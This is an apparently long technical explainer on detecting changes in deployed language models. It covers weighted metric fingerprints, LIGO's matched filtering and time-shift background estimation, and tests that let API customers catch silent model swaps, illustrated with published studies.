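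*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of one common type of change. Operators save memory and time by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, either in its weights or in the *cache*, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the paper's six tests.

| Model and change | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) |
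|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, run again unchanged | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | −3.9 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | −5.6 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

In the Llama model, a drop in the mathematics score alone would point to the cache, while a drop in both mathematics and instruction-following would point to the weights. In the Mistral model, however, 4-bit weights lowered the mathematics score relatively little, so a pattern measured on one model is only a rough guide to another. The instruction-following figures are also imprecise. That test has only 541 questions, so the 3.9-point drop has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

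A pattern measured on test questions may also differ from the pattern in live metrics. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines when an update's effect on offline tests predicts its effect on users. A company can learn this from past updates, but only if the next update is of the same kind. Noise in the past measurements also makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In one numerical example, a true squared correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.24. Schultzberg found only a weak relationship in 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, even though both effects were measured precisely. This shows that the prediction can fail, but the experiments did not involve updates to a language model, so they don't show how often it would fail for an AI service.

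The most direct solution is to inject the fault into a small random share of live traffic. This measures g in the metrics the operator monitors, but it gives some users worse answers.

### Obtaining the noise covariance

The simplest way to estimate C is to record the daily metrics over a period with no changes. Running an unchanged model repeatedly on a fixed set of questions is quicker, but leaves out the noise from variation in the questions users ask, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls *data noise*.

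In the worked example, most of the noise comes from the traffic. Suppose the rest comes from the model's own randomness. In repeated runs on fixed questions, the two metrics would then be uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 0.45. With noise estimates from these runs, the formula would give chat success no weight, so the operator would monitor coding success alone. The threshold would be far too low, giving a false-alarm rate of 23%.

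Repeated runs suit a different kind of monitor, which sends the same questions to the old and new versions and compares the answers one by one. The difficulty of each question then affects both versions and largely cancels out, as traffic noise does in the fingerprint. Kübler and colleagues tested the 8-bit cache in the Llama model this way and found that it lowered accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. The signal-to-noise ratio was 4.2, but would have been 1.8 if the two sets of answers had been treated as independent.

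Only questions that one version gets right and the other wrong provide evidence in this comparison. Kübler and colleagues therefore ran the original model ten times with some added randomness and removed the questions whose result never changed. This cut a set of 12,032 questions almost in half but kept 86 to 89% of those on which the compressed models differed from the original.

Either estimate of C can go out of date. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) reports that a well-tuned check can become unreliable as the mix of work changes, new dependencies appear or a software library starts producing new kinds of error. Meta's engineers can test a proposed check on past incidents and past noise before they use it. An operator could test a set of weights the same way, and repeat the test whenever the traffic changes.

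### Evidence from related uses

No published work appears to apply these weights to the daily metrics of a language-model service. The case for using them there is untested and rests on the mathematics and on results from related problems. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) derives a similar signal-to-noise ratio for language models, but for the probabilities of individual output tokens (words or parts of words).

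The closest match is in A/B testing, where a company gives two versions of a product to two random groups of users. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) studied 153 such experiments on two short-video apps. It combines ten quick metrics, such as user activity and feedback, into one meant to predict an experiment's effect on a slower main metric. For each past experiment with a known outcome, one of its methods multiplies the inverse covariance by the difference between the two groups, with a little shrinkage. The resulting weights are the optimal fingerprint for that experiment, and the method averages them over all these experiments.

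On experiments left out of the calculation, the averaged weights gave a median signal-to-noise ratio of 3.1, but sometimes indicated with high confidence that the worse version was better. One likely reason is that the experiments changed different things, so the average mixed several patterns. Jeunen and Ustimenko avoided these errors by choosing weights that worked reasonably well across all the experiments, which lowered the mean ratio from 7.3 to 4.3. The resulting metric was not significantly better than the best single quick metric, but adding it to the main metric and the best quick ones increased the share of real differences detected by 25 to 30%.

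Kübler and colleagues published counts that allow a small test on language models. In the Llama 8B model, weights based on the damage from 4-bit storage give a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.5 when applied to the damage from the 8-bit cache, compared with 4.2 when every question counts equally. Both types of damage are measured against the same run of the original model, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. On a 70B Llama model, without the mathematics test, the same weights raise the ratio from 2.0 to 2.2 for the 8-bit cache, but lower it from 4.2 to 4.0 for a version that uses 8-bit numbers in most of its calculations.

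## Gravitational waves: searching for many possible patterns in irregular noise

The operator in the worked example was looking for one fault with a known pattern in regular noise. Astronomers looking for gravitational waves don't know which of many patterns will arrive, and their instruments produce bursts of noise far larger than most signals.

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that very dense objects, such as black holes, make as they circle each other and collide. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for them with two detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. Each detector compares the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms. The first wave LIGO detected changed the difference in their lengths by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

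### Matched filtering

Physicists can calculate the waveform of a collision from general relativity. *Matched filtering* slides this predicted waveform, or *template*, along the detector's output and measures how well the two agree at each moment:

1. Split the output and the template into their frequencies.
2. At each frequency, multiply the two together and divide by the noise power, which is the variance of the noise at that frequency.
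3. Add up the results over all frequencies, and divide by the standard deviation that noise alone would give this sum.
4. Repeat for every possible arrival time.

With the template scaled so that noise alone gives a standard deviation of 1, the score for arrival time t is

score(t) = ∫ s(f) T*(f) e^(2πift) / S(f) df

where s(f) is the output at frequency f, T*(f) is the complex conjugate of the template, and S(f) is the noise power. Allen (2004), in *A χ² time-frequency discriminator for gravitational wave detection*, derives the formula by maximising the signal-to-noise ratio. It is the same weighting as C⁻¹g, because stationary noise is uncorrelated between frequencies and C then has only the noise powers on its diagonal.

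LIGO's noise comes mainly from ground vibrations at low frequencies and from fluctuations in the laser light at high ones. The noise is non-stationary because both the detector and its surroundings change. One of the searches described in *GW150914* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) therefore re-measured the noise power every 34 minutes, which tracks slow changes but not short bursts.

### A bank of templates

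The waveform depends on the masses and spins of the two objects, which astronomers don't know in advance. They therefore filter the data with a *template bank*, a grid of waveforms spaced closely enough that any signal in the target range resembles at least one of them. When LIGO began observing with upgraded detectors in 2015, its bank had about 250,000 templates. In a test on 100,000 simulated signals, more than 99% lost less than 3% of their signal-to-noise ratio through imperfect matching. Even a 3% loss shrinks the volume of space the search covers by about 9%.

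Every extra template gives noise another chance to produce a false match, but the threshold needed to hold the false-alarm rate steady rises slowly. A single one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs a threshold of 1.6 standard deviations, while 250,000 independent tests with a combined rate of 5% need 5.1. Neighbouring templates also overlap heavily. In one search, 10 to 100 basic waveforms were enough to build each group of about 1,000 templates, so the bank amounts to far fewer independent tests than it has templates.

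A search also tests every arrival time. Even so, if the noise were normally distributed, the highest score produced by chance in one detector over 16 days would be only about 8. Real detector noise can produce much higher scores. *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (Usman, Nitz and colleagues, 2015) shows a burst of noise that produced scores of around 1,000, although it looked nothing like a template.

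### Checking the whole pattern

A large enough disturbance can give a high score by matching only part of a template. Allen's *chi-squared test* checks whether the rest of the pattern is present. It divides the frequencies into *p* bands chosen so that a real signal should contribute equally to the score in each. If z is the total score and zⱼ is the contribution of band j, the test calculates

χ² = p × the sum of (zⱼ − z/p)² over all bands

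For a real signal that matches the template, this averages p − 1, however strong the signal is. Allen compares a simulated signal with a burst of real detector noise, using four bands:

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Total score | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated signal | 2.25 | 2.44 | 1.87 | 2.64 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Burst of noise | 0.23 | 0.84 | 5.57 | 2.33 | 9.0 | 68.4 |

The total scores are almost the same, but most of the burst's score comes from one band. A matching signal in normal noise would produce a χ² as large as 68.4 about once in 10¹⁴ cases.

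LIGO's search reduces the score when χ² is too high instead of rejecting the event. Its formula would lower the burst's score from 9.0 to about 2.1 and leave the simulated signal's unchanged. *A targeted coherent search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescences* (2010) describes a related check that compares the scores of different templates. A noise burst tends to score highly against many templates, whereas a real signal produces a predictable spread of scores.

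These checks can also penalise real signals. If the template is slightly wrong, the expected χ² grows with the square of the signal's strength. Allen shows that a mismatch of 3% can raise χ² by as much as 6% of the squared score, which is 24 for a signal with a score of 20. A fixed limit on χ² could therefore reject the strongest signals, so the limit has to rise with the score.

### Measuring false alarms by shifting time

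Astronomers can't calculate the false-alarm rate from theory, because they have no complete model of the noise. They also can't shield a detector from gravitational waves to record noise alone. Instead, they rely on having two detectors. A gravitational wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel from one to the other, so the search accepts an event only if data from both detectors match the same template within 15 milliseconds.

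To find out how often noise passes this test, the researchers shift the timestamps of one detector's data by a tenth of a second and run the comparison again. No real wave can now appear at the same time in both, so any match is a coincidence. They repeat this with every possible shift. For T seconds of data and shifts of δ seconds, the total amount of background is

T² / δ

Shifting 16 days of data in steps of 0.1 seconds produces the equivalent of about 608,000 years of background data. The researchers then count how many chance events in this background score at least as high as the candidate.

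The method requires disturbances in the two detectors to be independent, though the noise need not be normally distributed. A lightning strike or power surge that affected both sites would make coincidences more common in the real data than in the shifted data. LIGO checks for this with seismometers, magnetometers and other sensors at each site. The 608,000 years are also recombinations of the same 16 days, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of a disturbance that didn't occur in those days.

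Usman and colleagues add that the quality of the data should not change much during the period, since otherwise the time shifts mix good and bad data. A shorter period avoids this but limits how rare a false alarm the search can measure. One search described in *GWTC-4.0* (2025) takes its background from only about the preceding five hours, to keep up with changes in the detectors, so it can't measure false-alarm rates below about one in 100 years.

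### The first detection

On 14 September 2015, both LIGO detectors recorded a signal that rose in frequency from 35 to 250 hertz in a fraction of a second. It reached the Livingston detector about 7 milliseconds before the one at Hanford. Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, identified it as the collision of two black holes about 36 and 29 times the mass of the sun. They named the signal GW150914, after the date.

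The matched-filter search compared 16 days of data with the 250,000 templates. GW150914 had a combined signal-to-noise ratio of 24, and its χ², divided by the value expected for a real signal, was 1.0 at Hanford and 0.7 at Livingston. It scored higher than every chance event in the 608,000 years of background, so the researchers could only put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. They had grouped the templates into three classes with different noise, each of which could produce a false alarm, so they divided 608,000 by three to get a limit of one in 203,000 years.

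The second-best candidate had a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.6. Noise would produce one like it every 2.3 years, which gives a 2% chance of at least one in 16 days. That would pass a conventional 5% test, but the researchers did not claim it as a detection.

The LIGO researchers had set up the search using earlier data, and froze its settings once they knew of GW150914. Changing the settings afterwards could have made the event look more significant than it was.

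Detections have since become routine. *GWTC-5.0* (LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, 2026) lists 390 candidates that are each more likely than not to be real. The 161 new ones come from about ten months of observation in 2024 and early 2025, a rate of nearly four a week. Real-time searches issued 114 high-significance alerts in those months, and the researchers later retracted nine.

Weak candidates still need individual checks. *Lurkers at the Threshold* (Williams, 2026) analysed 42 candidates from the previous catalogue that were probably real but had false-alarm rates of at least one a year. Twenty-nine passed the validation tests, seven were consistent with noise or affected by instrument faults, and six gave results that could not be interpreted reliably.

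### Searching without templates

The first search to find GW150914 used no templates, unlike the matched filter, and reported the signal within three minutes. It looks for bursts of extra energy that have the same form in both detectors, and penalises energy that the two don't share. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) says such searches could also detect exploding stars, or black holes on elongated orbits. Template searches can miss these signals. *GWTC-5.0: Methods for Identifying and Characterizing Gravitational-wave Transients* (2026) explains that the waveform models behind the catalogue assume nearly circular orbits.

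Even a rough idea of the pattern helps a broad search. The template-free search gave GW150914 a false-alarm rate of one in 8,400 years among events of any shape, excluding known types of noise. The rate was below one in 22,500 years among only those events whose frequency rises over time, as it does when two objects spiral together.

In the catalogue, the two kinds of search can rate the same event very differently. For a candidate on 30 May 2024, two template searches estimated fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 years, while a search with minimal assumptions about the waveform estimated 88 a year. For a candidate two days later, the search with minimal assumptions estimated one false alarm in 12 years, while the three template searches estimated more than one a year. With only one kind of search, one of these events would have looked like noise.

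### What carries over to a deployed model

An operator could build a bank of fault patterns from past bugs and injected faults, calculate the optimal fingerprint for each, and watch for the highest score. With 20 patterns and a combined false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.8 standard deviations. Detecting a fault that matches one of the patterns takes about 2.2 times as much data as when the operator knows which fault to expect. Compared with that same known-fault case, a broad test takes 2.6 times as much data with ten metrics and almost five times as much with 50. The bank is therefore hardly worth building for ten metrics but could be valuable for 50.

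The patterns will match less closely than LIGO's. If the three test scores quoted earlier from Kübler and colleagues were equally noisy and uncorrelated, a monitor built on Llama's pattern for 4-bit weights would lose about 15% of its signal-to-noise ratio on Mistral, five times the loss that LIGO's bank allows. To detect faults outside the bank, the operator would need a broad test or a monitor that learns the pattern as data arrive.

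A check on the whole pattern would be simple to add. Suppose a fault is expected to shift four uncorrelated metrics equally, each with a standard deviation of 1. If all four shift by 1.5, the fingerprint's score is 3. If a logging error shifts only one metric, by 6, the score is also 3. But in that case the squared differences from the best-fitting equal shift add up to 27, when noise alone would give about 3. Astronomers can discard an event that fails this kind of check, because they have no use for bursts of noise. An operator should still investigate, since the failure may point to a different fault.

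The operator can also measure the false-alarm rate without assuming normally distributed noise, by running the complete monitor on past periods when nothing changed. The measured rate includes the effects of autocorrelation, overlapping patterns and odd days. But four unchanged weeks are too few to distinguish one false alarm a year from five.

### What does not carry over

Physicists used general relativity to calculate the waveform of two colliding black holes before anyone had observed such a collision. No comparable theory predicts how a software bug will change a model's refusals or answer length, so an operator has to measure each pattern.

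The operator also lacks a second detector with independent noise. Two server regions are a poor substitute because they share weekly rhythms, news events and often the same kinds of users. If an alarm required both regions to look unusual on the same day, the operator could shift 28 days of one region's data against the other's and obtain about two years of background. But shifting the data breaks the links between the regions, so false alarms would look rarer than they are. Shifting by whole weeks would preserve the weekly rhythm but not the effect of shared news events, and it allows only three shifts, which give 84 days of background.

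Parallel regions are more useful for comparison. If the operator installs an update in one region first, traffic noise tends to affect both regions while a fault in the update affects only one, which is the reverse of LIGO's situation. Subtracting one region's metrics from the other's then removes much of the shared noise, as subtracting chat success did in the worked example. This works only while the regions run different versions and their users behave alike.

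## Silent changes in language models served over the internet

An operator can compare two regions because it decides which version each one runs. Its customers can't do this because they send text to an *API*, an interface through which their software reaches the model over the internet, and see only what comes back. If a customer's software starts to fail on Friday, the customer usually can't look up whether the provider changed something on Thursday.

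*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how nine developers that sell access to their own models publicly report changes. All nine offer versioned model names, but none publishes enough for an outsider to check that the model answering requests is the one in its safety evaluations. A name can also stay the same when the model changes, as DeepSeek's deepseek-chat did through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Providers can also change behaviour without changing the model, by editing hidden instructions, adding a filter or sending requests to different servers.

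Customers can send identical prompts every time, so the only noise left comes from the model's random choice of words and from the servers.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model scores every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how strongly it favours high-scoring tokens. At temperature 1 it picks a token at random, with probabilities calculated from the scores. At temperature 0 it picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

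In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Researchers at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

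Because of rounding, the answer one customer gets depends slightly on how many other people are using the server. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions.

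Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built the same approach into their software, but a customer can't assume that a provider has switched it on.

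Any two of the 1,000 Feynman answers had less than an 8% chance of matching, so a customer who compared today's answer with yesterday's word for word would see a "change" almost every day, even if the model had stayed the same. The customer has to measure how much the answers vary when the model has not changed, preferably at both busy and quiet hours.

### Comparing samples of text

One solution is to collect many answers at two different times, or from two providers, and test whether both sets could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Their test then calculates

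average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If nothing has changed, this value is zero on average. The customer can use a *permutation test* to find out how large it can get by chance. They pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, recalculate the value, and repeat this many times. The test signals a change if the original value is larger than, say, 95% of the values from the random splits. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise.

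In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77% for changes such as storing the model's weights with fewer bits or adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 *endpoints* (one model as served by one provider) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. On one test, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

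Much simpler prompts are enough to detect the replacement of a whole model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit resellers by asking a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option. The test asks each of five such questions 50 times and compares the counts with those from the official service. It combines the five results so that a large difference on one question can decide the outcome. Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

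A reseller could make the substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for one request in ten, the counts shift a tenth as far, and by the square-root rule the customer needs about 100 times as many answers to detect the change.

### Tracking the probabilities

A single sampled token reveals little about the probabilities behind it. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these in a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. The servers cause these values to vary slightly between requests, so the test averages each token's value over several requests. It then calculates the average absolute difference between two periods and applies a permutation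 test to it.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change such tests can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by training the model briefly on extra conversations (*fine-tuning*), deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The alterations range from drastic to tiny, and the lightest fine-tuning is one step on one conversation.

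They report results as the *ROC AUC*, the probability that a test's statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are for testing one endpoint hourly for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | ROC AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Score on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
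| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

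The main drawback is that most APIs don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

### The signal in a single token

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by the same team with two new members, comes close to this sensitivity using only the text of the answers. The method starts from a formula for how much one answer, of one token, can reveal about a small change in the model:

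SNR² = h'J'F⁻¹Jh

- **h** is the direction of the change. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and h lists how far each one moves relative to the others. The whole list is scaled to length 1.
- **J** is a table of sensitivities. It gives the amount by which the probability of each possible first token changes when each parameter moves slightly. Multiplying J by h therefore gives the shift in the token probabilities.
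- **F** is the noise covariance of a single answer. A token with probability p either appears or doesn't, which has variance p(1 − p). Two tokens with probabilities p and q have covariance −pq, because only one of them can come first. (One token is left out of the table, since the probabilities must add up to 1.)

If we write g for Jh and C for F, this is g'C⁻¹g, the quantity Hasselmann used for climate patterns. It applies to one answer and a change of size 1. For n answers and a change of size ε, the total signal-to-noise ratio is ε√n times the SNR. As in the worked example, a one-sided test with 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection needs a total ratio of 2.49.

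### Why tied tokens are so sensitive

The formula becomes much simpler when only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming first. Let T be the temperature, p the probability of one of the two tokens, and d how much the change in the model alters the gap between their scores.

1. The probability p depends on the gap divided by T, so the change shifts p by about p(1 − p) d / T.
2. The standard deviation of a single answer is √(p(1 − p)).
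3. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives

signal-to-noise ratio per answer = d √(p(1 − p)) / T

Lowering the temperature T has two opposite effects on how much the probabilities change when the scores change. Dividing the scores by a smaller T makes the probabilities respond more sharply, but it also concentrates probability on the highest-scoring option, which shrinks p(1 − p) and weakens the response.

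If one token is ahead, the second effect dominates. The probability of the other token falls exponentially as T approaches zero, so the ratio also goes to zero. The model gives the same answer before and after the change, so the customer learns nothing. If the two tokens are exactly tied, p stays at one half however low the temperature is. The ratio is then d / 2T, which grows without limit as T falls. The paper proves the same result for any number of tied tokens, unless the change moves all their scores by the same amount, which is extremely unlikely.

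The next table gives the number of answers needed to detect a change that alters the gap by only 0.01.

| Temperature | Two tokens tied | One token ahead by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 260,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 93,000 |
| 0.01 | 25 | about 3 × 10²² |

At temperature 1 it hardly matters which prompt the customer uses. At 0.01, the choice of prompt decides whether detection is easy or impossible.

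The paper calls prompts with tied leading tokens *border inputs*. In theory exact ties should almost never happen, but the paper reports many. It attributes them to rounding, which can make two nearly equal scores identical, and to variation between runs, which tips near-ties one way or the other. The server noise that spoils word-for-word comparison therefore helps this method. If a provider removed the noise, fewer prompts would look tied at temperature 0, but the customer could then treat any difference as a sign that something had changed.

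### Finding and using border inputs

The method, called B3IT, has three steps:

1. Send the model many one-token prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer appears at baseline.
3. At each later check, send the five prompts three times each and compare the proportions with the baseline.

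For each prompt, the comparison takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the proportions, then averages the results over all prompts. A prompt that goes from an even split between two answers to only one of them scores 0.5.

Using five tied prompts reduces false alarms. With only one, an unchanged model would give three identical answers a quarter of the time, and the tie would appear to have broken. If the prompts are independent, this would happen on all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

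Here the customer chooses what to measure, whereas the methods in the earlier sections took the metrics as given and looked for the best weights. Both J and F depend on the prompt and the temperature, and a border input at low temperature makes the ratio large for almost any h. The customer doesn't need an expected pattern, so B3IT works as a broad test without the usual loss of power. Kübler and colleagues used a weaker form of the same idea when they dropped test questions whose result never changed.

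However, the prompts work only for the model on which the customer found them. If a prompt is a border input at one provider, the odds that it is also one at another provider of the same model are 2.4 times as high as for other prompts. For a different model, the odds are only 1.07 times as high. After a real change, the customer may have to search for new prompts.

### How well it works

The controlled test used nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and an extended version of TinyChange. B3IT reached a ROC AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best text-only method, Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step.

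A ROC AUC of 0.90 is of limited use for judging a continuous monitor because it summarises performance over all possible thresholds. A customer who checks every hour can use only the strictest ones, since even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 88 false alarms a year. The customer therefore needs to combine evidence from many checks. Chauvin and colleagues suggest a CUSUM for log probabilities, which would also suit border inputs.

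For the field test, the researchers looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. The monitoring had begun earlier, on a different list of 93 endpoints. The researchers checked 53 of these once a day for 23 days. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more.

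Eight endpoints met this condition. A public record directly confirms one of the changes. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. Two more changes involved a DeepSeek model on other providers. Together AI redirected requests for the same model to a newer version on 23 January, so those providers may have made a similar swap. The other five changes are unexplained.

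The field test shows that the method is practical, since hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint a year. It is weaker evidence that the method is sensitive, because much cruder tests would also have caught the one confirmed change, a replacement of the whole model, and nobody knows how many changes the monitor missed.

### Fixed prompts and accumulated evidence

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, a system called Stability Monitor. (Its "fingerprints" are samples of a model's answers, unrelated to optimal fingerprints.) The system uses the same prompts for every model, so it doesn't need to search for prompts and can keep monitoring after a change. In each round, it sends 800 short requests and converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content. A permutation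 test compares these with the baseline round. The system accumulates evidence from round to round, and when the evidence crosses a threshold, it reports a change and adopts the latest round as its new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on their own server, with one round an hour. They replaced the model with one from another family, moved to a newer version, switched the serving software and stored the weights in 8 bits instead of 16. The system detected each change in the next round. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, detection took 18 rounds. No single round contained enough evidence of such a small change, but the evidence added up over many rounds was eventually sufficient, as in Page's chart.

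A test at temperature 0 might never have detected that change, because it doesn't use the setting that changed. Customers who use a model at temperature 0.7 should therefore run at least some of their checks at that temperature.

In November 2025, Stability Monitor tracked Kimi K2 at several providers. It reported no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every round at DeepInfra triggered an alarm. DeepInfra was probably not updating the model every few hours. The permutation test compares the difference between rounds with the variation within them. If a provider spreads its requests over different machines and the mix varies through the day, the rounds will differ even though nothing new has happened. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell a change from constant mild instability in an endpoint.

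Chauvin and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing each endpoint with its own history. They reported a change only when the difference between two successive days was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This prevents repeated alarms at an unstable endpoint, but it also hides moderate changes there.

### Changed is not the same as worse

Almost any update alters the distribution of a model's answers slightly, and a sensitive enough test will detect it. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it didn't show that the answers had become worse. One of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues found was probably a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text, since the probabilities had stayed the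 same.

The size of a difference between endpoints is a poor guide to harm. Gao and colleagues found a squared correlation of only 0.39 between the distance separating endpoints and the difference in their accuracy on a programming test. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both failed nearly every task in different ways.

Border inputs provide even less information about the size of a change. A tie can break as completely after one step of fine-tuning as after the whole model is replaced, so the alarm looks the same in both cases. When the method is used to warn of harm, this high sensitivity is its main weakness.

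The cause of a change is equally hard to determine from outside. Miao and colleagues found that altered settings could make their test reject an endpoint that was still serving the right model. They point out that a customer who sees only text can't tell a substituted model from added instructions or a new search tool.

Tests can also miss harmful changes. A test that checks only the first token won't detect that answers have become shorter or that the model has started to lose track of long conversations. A provider that recognised the test prompts could send them to the original model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test doesn't guarantee a faithful service, because the test covers only the samples evaluated.

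Chauvin and colleagues recommend using a cheap, sensitive test to decide when to run a thorough one. A B3IT check takes 15 requests of one token each, whereas a thorough test would need about 1,400 independent tasks before the change and as many after it to reliably detect a drop of three percentage points from a 90% success rate. The customer has to run the first set in advance, since the old version may no longer be available once the cheap test detects a change.

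Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar division for regulation. If a model's answers drifted by more than a set amount, the provider would have to document the change. The provider would have to repeat its safety evaluations only if the model's abilities or refusals on a fixed set of tests had shifted substantially, or if the model had gained a new dangerous ability. Their thresholds are only illustrative. They also found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so outsiders who ran these tests might breach those terms.

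## Clinical notes written by AI: learning the pattern while monitoring

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's note. A hospital can't test one by sending it the same prompts every day, as an API customer can, because every appointment is different. The drafts can contain serious errors. *AI and the Clinical Note* (Yazdany, 2026) describes a patient whose doctor stopped the drug tacrolimus because of its side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus".

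In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) monitored the edits that rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) made to an AI scribe's draft notes before signing them. There are endless ways to turn text edits into metrics, so their method learns which pattern to look for as the notes arrive, while still limiting false alarms. Co-author Jinoos Yazdany directs UCSF's AI monitoring, which aims to check AI tools continuously across the health system, according to UCSF's *Who We Are*.

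### Narrow and broad measures

Zhou and colleagues start from the choice between a monitor aimed at one pattern and a broad one, which they describe as a conflict between sensitivity and breadth. No test can avoid this conflict entirely. In *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, Janssen (2000) studied tests that assume nothing about the shape of the data's distribution, which can change in infinitely many directions. Any such test has a good chance of detecting a change in only a finite number of directions, which the choice of test fixes in advance. In all other directions, a change of limited size barely raises the chance of an alarm.

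Liu, Gao and Samworth (2019), in *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection*, worked out the cost of breadth for *p* independent, equally noisy metrics, of which an unknown set of *s* shift. Apart from a very slow growth with the length of the record, the smallest detectable squared shift is proportional to

- √p, if s is at least √p
- s × ln(ep/s²), if s is smaller

It doesn't grow with p for someone who knows the direction. One of the monitors in the UCSF study represents each note as 384 numbers. If these were uncorrelated, a broad test like Hotelling's would need about 12 times as much data as a test aimed in the right direction. When only one of the 384 numbers shifts, the formula gives about 7 instead of 20. A change is therefore easier to find if it is concentrated in one metric, even when nobody knows which one.

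### Choosing the direction after seeing the data

An operator can't avoid the conflict by looking at the new data first and testing for whatever has moved, because noise always moves something. Suppose ten uncorrelated metrics are unchanged apart from noise, and the operator tests for a shift in the direction in which today's data depart furthest from the baseline. At the usual 5% threshold, this test gives a false alarm 99% of the time.

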